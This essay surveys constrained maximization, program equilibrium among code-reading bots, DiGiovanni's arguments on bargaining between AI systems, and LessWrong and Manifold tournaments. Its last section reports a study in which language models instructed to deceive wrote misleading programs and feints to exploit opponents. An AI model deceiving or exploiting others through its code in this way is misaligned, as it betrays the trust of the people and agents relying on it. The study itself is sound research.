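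Sobel gives a three-person example that shows another difficulty. Two people are constrained maximizers and the third is a straightforward maximizer who always defects. If all three defect, each gets 2. If the two constrained maximizers cooperate, they each get 3, so they cooperate even though the third defects. Neither would gain by becoming a straightforward maximizer, because the remaining constrained maximizer would get only 1 by cooperating and would therefore defect too. But the third person benefits from their cooperation and would do worse by joining in. The example assumes that constrained maximizers cooperate whenever the arrangement still benefits them, even if someone else stays out. This kind of free riding cannot happen with only two people, because a constrained maximizer facing a straightforward maximizer has nobody to cooperate with.

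Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's argument works only for a single rational person entering a population that simply follows rules. If two rational people each choose a disposition strategically, both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. The earlier calculation shows one reason. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.2, a person benefits from becoming a constrained maximizer only if the other is more than 20% likely to become one too. If each expects the other to remain a straightforward maximizer, neither has a reason to change.

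### Whether the cooperation is voluntary

Gauthier describes moral cooperation both as a constraint on self-interest and as voluntary. In *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), MacIntosh argues that it cannot be both, and considers two possible accounts of the disposition to cooperate.

The disposition to cooperate could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes people cooperate whatever they prefer at the time. Their cooperation is then constrained but not voluntary. Or the disposition could be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. Cooperation is then voluntary but unconstrained, because they are doing what they most want to do. MacIntosh considers this second account the better one. But people with this preference have different payoffs, so they are no longer in a prisoner's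 dilemma with each other.

Timing also creates a problem. Suppose two people reveal their dispositions and then act one after the other. Until the first has acted, the second benefits from being a constrained maximizer. After that, the second would benefit from losing that disposition. MacIntosh argues that if rational acts are those that come from a disposition it is beneficial to have, the second person should now become a straightforward maximizer and defect. The first foresees this and defects as well. An irrevocable disposition would restore cooperation, and it might be rational to want one, but on his view those who acquire it have rationally caused themselves to behave irrationally.

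McClennen proposes resolute choice as an alternative. Resolute people carry out a cooperative plan because, when the time comes, they prefer the act that the plan requires. They would still prefer the outcome of defecting alone if they considered it apart from the plan. McClennen concedes that "constrained" is a misleading word for such people, because they never act against their preferences among the available acts.

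The economist Amartya Sen made a similar proposal. MacIntosh objects that people have inconsistent preferences if they rank exploiting a cooperator above mutual cooperation as an outcome but below it as a choice. McClennen replies that preferences can reasonably depend on context, and that it is sometimes useful if they do.

### The threat-ignorer

Parfit grants that people may be too translucent to deceive each other and that some dispositions are worth having, but he denies that it must be rational to act on them. His example is two transparent people on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller, who tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other manages to become a threat-ignorer, so threatening that person becomes pointless. This seems to be the best disposition to have. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up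 unless he gets a coconut. If the threat-ignorer acts on the disposition and ignores the threat, both die.

Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on any disposition one acquired in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He accepted the implication that the threat-ignorer should refuse. He later added that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make one's life go better. The threat-ignorer no longer has reason to believe this, so the revised view does not require them to refuse.

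Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved the threat-ignorer's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would lead to freedom instead of slavery. Acquiring the disposition was good on balance, so the revised view again implies that the threat-ignorer should refuse. Yet refusing still seems irrational.

Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. That gives the right answer on the island, but Parfit argues that it undermines the case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement. If one of them can later break the agreement quickly and secretly, being trustworthy no longer benefits that person, and the new view implies that breaking the agreement is rational. The same problem arises in MacIntosh's example of people who act in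 turn.

A second case, which Parfit names after the economist Thomas Schelling, involves a temporary disposition. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him insane for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are rational because they persuade the robber that the man is immune to threats. In Parfit's revised version, the robber sees him take the drug and already knows its effects, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Gauthier's view still implies that burning them is rational, because the insanity itself is useful.

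Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, one cannot consistently accept the policy and reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that the intention to retaliate could be rational but denied that retaliation would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. A deterrent policy needs the intention to work, but not the retaliation, which would take place only after deterrence had failed.

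Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality. He originally claimed that, under the standard self-interest theory, people should believe his theory. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's incompatible theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, it can't support Gauthier's. Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard theory, but Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true.

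Sobel makes a similar point about preferences. Some people might be sure that only those who don't want wealth gain it. They could still rationally want wealth for what it makes possible, even though wanting it would keep them from getting it.

These cases show that an act is not always rational just because it comes from a useful disposition. The inference might still hold for a narrower group of dispositions, including trustworthiness. A defender would then have to explain why it holds for keeping a promise but not for ignoring a fatal threat, even though both acts are harmful to the agent and both come from dispositions that were worth acquiring.

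### Behaviour games and disposition games

*Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality* (Barnes, 1997) distinguishes games that reward behaviour from games that reward dispositions. In a behaviour game, such as Newcomb's problem, a player's prize depends on a prediction of what they will do, while in a disposition game it depends on the disposition itself. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a disposition game in which a host pays a player for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not the player later drinks it. Barnes also counts the prisoner's dilemma as a disposition game.

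Barnes argues that people who hold the orthodox theory do significantly better in disposition games than followers of Gauthier. Orthodox players can cultivate a weakness of will that disposes them to drink the toxin, even though they consider drinking it irrational. This wins them the prize, and sometimes they then overcome the weakness and avoid the toxin too. Followers of Gauthier never avoid the toxin after winning the prize, because they consider it rational to drink. In behaviour games, followers of Gauthier do slightly better than orthodox players. The argument depends on people being able to control their own weakness of will, a skill that Barnes acknowledges has drawbacks.

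The distinction also comes up on LessWrong, where Chappell argues in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that irrationality can be beneficial. Chappell imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is sufficiently rational. A commenter replied that the decision theories popular on the forum are meant for situations where what people would do matters, but not why.

Programs can face either kind of situation. CliqueBot responds to the other program's text, not to what that program would do, so a player facing it is in something like a disposition game. FairBot responds to what it can prove about the other program's output, which is closer to a behaviour game. A player could not use Barnes's method of acquiring a disposition and then overcoming it in either case, because the other program reads the same text that produces the player's output.

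### From the best program to a rational act

The program game avoids the objections about transparency and later changes of mind because its rules make each program readable and prevent anyone from changing it afterwards. The player also does not have to be a constrained maximizer. A straightforward maximizer choosing among programs submits CliqueBot when they expect to face CliqueBot, because it gives the highest payoff.

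McClennen describes a similar case. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma announce their choices and may revise them after hearing each other's. Once neither wants to change, a referee carries out their choices. These rules prevent either player from defecting alone, so each does better by cooperating, and constrained and straightforward maximizers make the same choice.

Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that attempts to make sense of constrained maximization either turn into orthodox game theory or conflict with its basic concepts. Program equilibrium belongs to orthodox game theory and does not need a new theory of rational action.

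For the same reason, it does not support Gauthier's premise that an act expressing a rational disposition is itself rational. The equilibrium condition compares the payoffs of submitting different programs. It does not assess whether C, the action two CliqueBots play, is rational. People who agree with either Gauthier or Parfit can therefore accept that two CliqueBots are an equilibrium.

The ε-grounded FairBot can produce a result much like the threat-ignorer's. If ε is small enough, a player who expects the other player to submit a copy too has good reason to submit it. If the other player submits DefectBot instead, the program may still cooperate, and its player then gets 0. The player's expectations can justify submitting the program without making it rational to cooperate with DefectBot.

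In the prisoner's dilemma, a program punishes by defecting, which also gives its own player a higher payoff than cooperating would. In other games, carrying out the punishment might badly hurt the program's own player, as nuclear retaliation might hurt the country that retaliates. The programs can still be in equilibrium, because the definition does not require a punishment that is never used to be worth carrying out.

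If the players had to carry out the programs by hand, the question of whether the act itself is rational would arise again. Suppose two players have exchanged copies of CliqueBot. Each compares the texts, sees that the instructions say to play C, and then presses a button marked C or D. If one presses C, the other gets 5 by pressing D and 3 by pressing C. On Gauthier's view, pressing C could be rational if a player benefits from being someone who follows the text. Parfit would deny that the benefit of having this disposition makes the act rational.

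## Which program to submit: many equilibria and no best program

Two CliqueBots are an equilibrium, but a player who expects to face a different program may do better with another one. Players need such expectations because no program is best against every opponent and the game has more than one equilibrium.

### No program is best against every opponent

For any program, one can write an opponent that defects against that program's exact text and cooperates with everything else, as a commenter on *Decision Theories* observed. Barasz and colleagues use this opponent to show that no program is best against all others. Even DefectBot earns only 1 against the opponent that defects against its text, while a copy of DefectBot with an extra space earns 5.

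Such opponents respond to how a program is written, so there might still be a best program against opponents that respond only to behavior. Barasz and colleagues study a class of such opponents, called modal agents. A modal agent's output depends only on what it can prove about the other program's outputs against the agent and against certain simpler programs. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not.

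There is no best modal agent either. If two modal agents ever behave differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot does better than CooperateBot against DefectBot, but CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot and FairBot earns 1.

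Whether a program is safe also depends on which opponents the rules allow. JustBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with FairBot. According to Barasz and colleagues, no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text earns 5 against JustBot, because it defects while JustBot cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot unless somebody builds one on purpose. That is a reasonable guess about likely opponents, but they leave open how to make it formal.

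### Halves of different equilibria

The folk theorem allows many cooperative equilibria, and the players may prefer different ones. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions an equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. Suppose each player submits one of two programs, both of which defect if the texts differ:

- The equal program cooperates if the texts match.
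- The unequal program, if the texts match, always cooperates for player 1 and cooperates with probability 0.6 for player 2.

These are the average payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2: equal | Player 2: unequal |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: equal** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: unequal** | 1, 1 | 1.8, 3.8 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria. If player 1 submits the equal program and player 2 the unequal one, each program is part of a cooperative equilibrium, but both defect.

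This can happen without either player making a mistake. Suppose each thinks the other is equally likely to submit either program. Both then expect 2 from the equal program, but from the unequal one player 1 expects 1.4 and player 2 expects 2.4. So player 1 submits the equal program, player 2 submits the unequal one, and each receives 1.

Mismatches can occur even in equilibrium. If player 1 submits the equal program with probability 7/12 and player 2 submits the unequal one with probability 5/7, neither can gain by changing their own probabilities. The texts then differ about 54% of the time. Player 1 receives about 1.57 on average and player 2 about 2.17, so both would do better if they always submitted the equal program.

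With FairBot or the ε-grounded FairBot, players no longer fail to cooperate just because their programs are written differently, but they can still submit programs that aim for different divisions of the payoffs. FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it only 60% of the time, because it cannot prove that such a program will cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot, with ε at 0.1, cooperates with that program 64% of the time. Its player receives about 2.38 and the other player about 2.58. Both do much better than under mutual defection, but the other player would have done better still by always cooperating.

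The equal outcome stands out in the prisoner's dilemma because the two players are in the same position. Other games may have no such outcome, or several. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot in other games leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem, which their paper does not try to solve.

### Why readable programs do not settle a bargain

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) disputes the claim that intelligent players should avoid a mismatch since both lose by it. It also disputes several related claims that he had met in discussions of how advanced AI systems would deal with one another. DiGiovanni expects such systems to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but he thinks the usual arguments don't establish that they will.

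He distinguishes choices that are optimal ex ante, given what a player knows when choosing, from choices that are optimal ex post, given what the other player actually did. In the example with two equally likely programs, both submissions were optimal ex ante. Ex post, player 1 would have done better with the unequal program, earning 1.8 instead of 1, and player 2 would have done better with the equal one. So a mismatch can be bad for everyone ex post even if no one chose badly.

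DiGiovanni agrees that programs can solve what he calls collective action problems, in which the players want the same outcome and only need to make their cooperation conditional. Bargaining problems, in which the players want different Pareto-optimal outcomes, are harder. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Both matching pairs in the table lead to outcomes of this kind. Programs can make either outcome stable, so making programs easier to read doesn't settle which one the players should choose.

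If only player 2 could read the opposing program before submitting one, there would be no mismatch, but player 1 could exploit this by submitting a program that defects 66% of the time against an opponent that always cooperates, and always defects if player 2 does not accept these terms. Player 2's best reply would be to accept and receive 1.02, while player 1 would receive 4.32. DiGiovanni argues more generally that a player who waits to learn the other's demand gives up the chance to influence it. Each player may therefore prefer to commit first, without knowing what the other will do.

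He responds to a proposal to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. For example, player 1's program could offer equal cooperation but accept the unequal split 70% of the time, with both players defecting otherwise. Demanding the unequal split would then earn player 2 an average of 2.96, slightly less than the 3 from equal cooperation. Player 1 would average 1.56, which is better than refusing every time.

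This deters player 2 only if player 2 chooses a program in response to player 1's policy. DiGiovanni asks why player 1 should count on that, since player 1 deliberately doesn't respond to player 2's policy when choosing its own. Player 2 may instead have reasoned that most opponents give in to firm demands. The policy would also work if nearly everyone adopted it independently, but for that to happen they would have to reason alike about bargaining. DiGiovanni doubts they would, because even players with the same decision theory may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

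Yudkowsky proposed that the players fall back gradually when their demands conflict. Each player prepares a list of outcomes that starts with the one they consider fair, such as 100 for each. Later outcomes are worse for both players, but especially for the one who wrote the list, who might get 98 while the other gets 99, then 96 while the other gets 98. Two players with somewhat different ideas of fairness should meet at an outcome that wastes a little but avoids conflict. A player who starts from a more selfish idea of fairness does worse against a fixed opponent, so nobody gains by exaggerating what they consider fair.

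DiGiovanni grants that the procedure works once both players have agreed to use it, but one of them might refuse. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to back down without the procedure, and doesn't mind conflict very much. Agreeing to the procedure would make disagreement less harmful, so player 2 might demand more than it would have without the procedure, and player 1 opts out. Player 2 could promise not to demand more, but player 1 would have to verify what player 2 would have demanded if player 1 had refused. That is harder than reading what a program does in the case that actually arises.

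Another suggestion is that players need no commitments if they are updateless, meaning that they act as a wiser version of their earlier self would have wanted and ignore information that would weaken their bargaining position. DiGiovanni thinks this might prevent commitments that overlook something, such as a compromise nobody had considered. But if two updateless players ignore what they know about each other's demands, they are in effect choosing simultaneously. Each may still make a high demand, hoping the other will make a low one.

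These arguments are weaker in the prisoner's dilemma than in a game without an obvious compromise. DiGiovanni himself expects extreme demands to be unusual, since more opponents will accept a fair one. This makes the equal program a sensible choice, but the case for it rests on what other players are likely to accept, which an equilibrium proof does not show.

### Whether to assume an equilibrium

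In the later essay *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni suggests that researchers studying bargaining between AI systems should ask what the bargainers would plausibly believe about each other and which program would seem best to them given those beliefs, instead of asking what would happen in equilibrium. He supports this with an example in which two players, Alice and Bob, might make incompatible demands even though they can submit fully credible conditional programs. He considers three ways for Bob to prevent this.

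Bob could read Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice's program might demand more if the server's records show that Bob looked, because looking suggests that he intends to adapt. Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict. But Alice's program can read Bob's, so she has a reason to make it demand more from such programs. In both cases, Bob may decide to risk conflict for a better deal. Alice and Bob might also reason so similarly that each can treat their own choice as settling the other's, but nothing guarantees this. DiGiovanni claims only that conditional programs do not rule out incompatible demands, not that such demands are inevitable or even rational.

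To predict an equilibrium, we need a reason to think that players will correctly anticipate each other. In this kind of bargaining, they may have a reason to avoid learning what the other will do, since a player who learns too much may get a worse deal. DiGiovanni cites the economist David Pearce, who observed in 1984 that predicting another player's choice by imagining yourself in their position assumes that they have only one rational choice.

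There are several replies, and DiGiovanni considers three:

- Players could learn about each other from past behavior. He answers that past decisions may have involved lower stakes, and that the other player's own beliefs have since changed, so it is unclear what to infer from them.
- Rational players could predict other rational players by introspection. He thinks it more realistic that there are several groups of rational players, and that introspection predicts only members of one's own group.
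- People's behavior might fit equilibrium models in practice. He replies that people routinely deviate from these models even in games with far fewer strategies.

His criticism is about using equilibrium to predict what players will do. The proof that two CliqueBots are an equilibrium still holds, because it does not depend on how the players came to submit them. Players who have agreed on a program text also have the correct beliefs that he thinks are hard to acquire.

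### Three standards for a program

When people call a program good, they may be applying any of three standards:

- **It belongs to an equilibrium.** CliqueBot, FairBot and DefectBot all meet this standard, and CooperateBot does not.
- **It is a best reply to an expected population.** Its average payoff is the highest available against the mixture of programs that the player expects to face.
- **It works with many differently written programs.** Harmless differences in the opposing program do not end cooperation.

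It is not always clear which differences are harmless. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asks how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. Cooperating rewards a small exploitation, but defecting loses nearly all the benefit of cooperation.

DefectBot shows how far apart the standards can be, since it belongs to an equilibrium but never cooperates with anything. For the population standard, suppose a player expects 30% of opponents to be CooperateBot, 30% DefectBot and 40% FairBot. The table includes PrudentBot, which, unlike FairBot, also requires the other program to defect against DefectBot:

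| | CooperateBot (30%) | DefectBot (30%) | FairBot (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

PrudentBot is a best reply here, because no program can earn more than 5, 1 and 3 against these three opponents. But if we replace the FairBots with CliqueBots, CliqueBot averages 3.0, PrudentBot 2.2 and FairBot 1.6. Each program still belongs to the same equilibria.

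### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

FairBot and PrudentBot both belong to cooperative equilibria, but PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and FairBot cooperates with it.

FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot may look like a virtue, since FairBot does not exploit a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues think this reaction comes from imagining CooperateBot as a person. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold decides whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus's "choice" is whether to mutate and put its host in hospital, which it almost never does. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return.

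Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent cannot both exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot if its choice depends only on how its opponent acts toward it. If such an agent reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot, it can prove that FairBot cooperates with it. It can prove the same of CooperateBot, so it cannot tell the two apart. PrudentBot distinguishes them by checking what each does against DefectBot.

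Oesterheld considers this test somewhat hacky. The player wants to know whether the other program would still cooperate if the player's own program defected, and cooperation with DefectBot is only indirect evidence of that. For example, we could change FairBot so that it cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and otherwise works as usual. PrudentBot would defect against this modified FairBot and earn 1, while the original FairBot would cooperate with it and earn 3.

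Filan suggested testing the right condition directly, with a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate even against defection. Oesterheld at first thought this might work, then objected that such a program may be unable to prove that its own first search fails. The theorem of Barasz and colleagues sets a more definite limit. Because the suggested program refers to no program besides its opponent, it cannot both exploit CooperateBot and reach mutual cooperation with FairBot, at least if its searches are of the kind they study.

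Exploiting CooperateBot can also be a mistake. Oesterheld describes a player who submits CooperateBot with probability x and otherwise a checker that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Against this lottery, a program that always defects earns 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x. A program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the checker earns 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x, which is more if x is below two thirds. The player who submits this lottery can protect the checker with a second checker that tests how programs treat the first, and so on.

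Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on where it came from. Oesterheld contrasted a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it with a CooperateBot submitted by someone who knows the literature on program equilibrium. Nobody simulates how people treat the rock, so there is no reason to cooperate with it. But an apparent CooperateBot from someone who knows the literature may be part of a scheme like the one with checkers. Filan objected that some people just write bad programs, and Oesterheld agreed that in a real tournament one should mostly try to exploit them.

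FairBot's leniency is also a disadvantage in populations. CooperateBot earns 3 among FairBots, just as a FairBot does, so nothing prevents CooperateBots from becoming common. Once they are, DefectBot can do well by exploiting them. Among PrudentBots, a CooperateBot earns 0 and cannot spread. But PrudentBot's more complicated test makes it harder for other programs to prove that it will cooperate, so it may reach mutual cooperation with fewer of them.

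### A tournament with one game per match

Alex Mennen's tournament on the forum LessWrong came close to the program game. Each entrant submitted one program written in Scheme. The program received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to output C or D. Every program played each of the others once, but did not play a copy of itself. A program that failed to answer in time earned no more than if it had cooperated, while its opponent earned as much as if it had defected. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

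*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three programs ignored the opposing code and chose at random. Sy's defected with probability 80%, and in the official run it happened to cooperate in only one of its twenty matches. (Oesterheld's recollection of a winner that contained the right words and then defected does not fit these results, if this is the tournament he meant.)

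Luck played a large part in the results. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter reran the tournament 100 times and found that Sy's program came third on average, with 34.95 points, behind Quinn's with 37.08 and selbram's with 36.15.

Selbram's program was meant to copy its opponent's behavior after checking that the opponent could reproduce its own code, but in practice it always defected. Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everything else after waiting nine seconds. Programs that simulated it ran out of time because of the delay, so they scored 0 instead of 1. Quinn expected careful opponents to defect anyway and wanted to lower their scores.

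Quinn's delay makes sense in a tournament with a prize for first place, but not in the program game, where a player gains nothing by lowering the other's payoff. Several commenters complained that the prize had turned a game in which both sides can gain into a contest that only one player could win.

The rules also excluded the best-known cooperative equilibrium. Entrants could not copy each other's code and programs did not meet themselves, so CliqueBot would have found no match and defected every time. Robust programs could have cooperated, but few entrants managed to write one. One entrant submitted a program despite noticing that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself. An entrant who submitted a CooperateBot explained in the discussion of the results that they had thought it might do well because the forum had seemed more interested in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting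 the unwary, but it did not do well.

According to another commenter, the serious entrants had prepared for other serious entrants and did not exploit the many simple programs. The results show which programs did well against these particular opponents, which is what the population standard measures. Testing for equilibrium would require fixing one program and checking whether any alternative did better against it.

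### A tournament with repeated games

A later tournament took place on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. Isaac King set the rules in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* Each entry was a line of JavaScript of at most 240 characters. It received the other program's code, its own code and the history of the match, and it could run the other program. Matches lasted between 1 and 100 games, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself. Of 62 submissions, 42 remained after disqualifications, many of them for syntax errors.

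If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. Only the winning program, by a user called Multicore, did better, with 85. The average score was 59.5. Tit for tat came tenth with 66, DefectBot came 26th with 57, and CooperateBot came last with 42.

Multicore's program simulated the opponent's next move, and then how the opponent would play the following two games if Multicore's program defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate now but defect in both later games, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited CooperateBots and cooperated with programs that punish defection. This is nearly the test that Oesterheld wanted for CooperateBot, and it is much easier to carry out in a repeated game, because a program can give its opponent an invented history that contains a defection. In a single game, the program would have to suppose that its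 own text produced a different output.

Some entries existed mainly to help others. Each person could submit three programs and bet on any entry, so a player could profit by choosing a likely winner and submitting programs that cooperated only with it. Four such programs favored Multicore's entry. Multicore had not arranged this, and the top five would have finished in the same order without them. The rules of a second tournament on Manifold included a request that players not form secret alliances.

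The results show that a short program can tell apart many of the opponents people actually write. They are weaker evidence about program equilibrium, because repetition can support cooperation even if no program reads another's code. The bets also gave some players a reason to submit programs that scored badly.

### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) replaced the human programmers with large language models, AI systems that can write text and code. They first tested whether twelve models could understand programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Given the code of one of 239 programs, a model had to predict whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the program's name and comments, and 84% of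 the time when they replaced all the names in the code with random strings. Models were less accurate on programs that randomize. Newer models may well do better.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, with different instructions:

- One type had to maximize its own payoff.
- A cooperative type had to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other side.
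- A deceptive type could mislead the other side, for instance through the way its code looked.

Each pairing had ten independent runs, and in each run the models submitted programs ten times. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, or the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of their own color and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that color. Before writing a new program, each model could read the other's previous program and the results so far.

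All three types generally scored best against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it to some degree, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the loss as moderate. Deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs by their apparent purpose, not by how often they output C or D. It found the most attempts at exploitation among the deceptive models, which were also the only ones to use feints with any frequency. The cooperative models mostly wrote defenses and rarely tried to exploit anyone. After the first submission, only 9.9% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

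The programs used the opposing code most in the first submission and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. The models still read each other's code between submissions, but their programs increasingly relied on the history of the match. Cooperation between such programs is more like ordinary cooperation in a repeated game than like cooperation between two CliqueBots.

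Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to see which of the three types of model would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. They call the results approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only the average payoffs of these three types, while a program equilibrium requires that no player could gain by submitting any other program.

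Two programs that play plain tit for tat for ten rounds fail this test. Each player receives 30 if both cooperate throughout, but either could earn 32 by submitting a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth.
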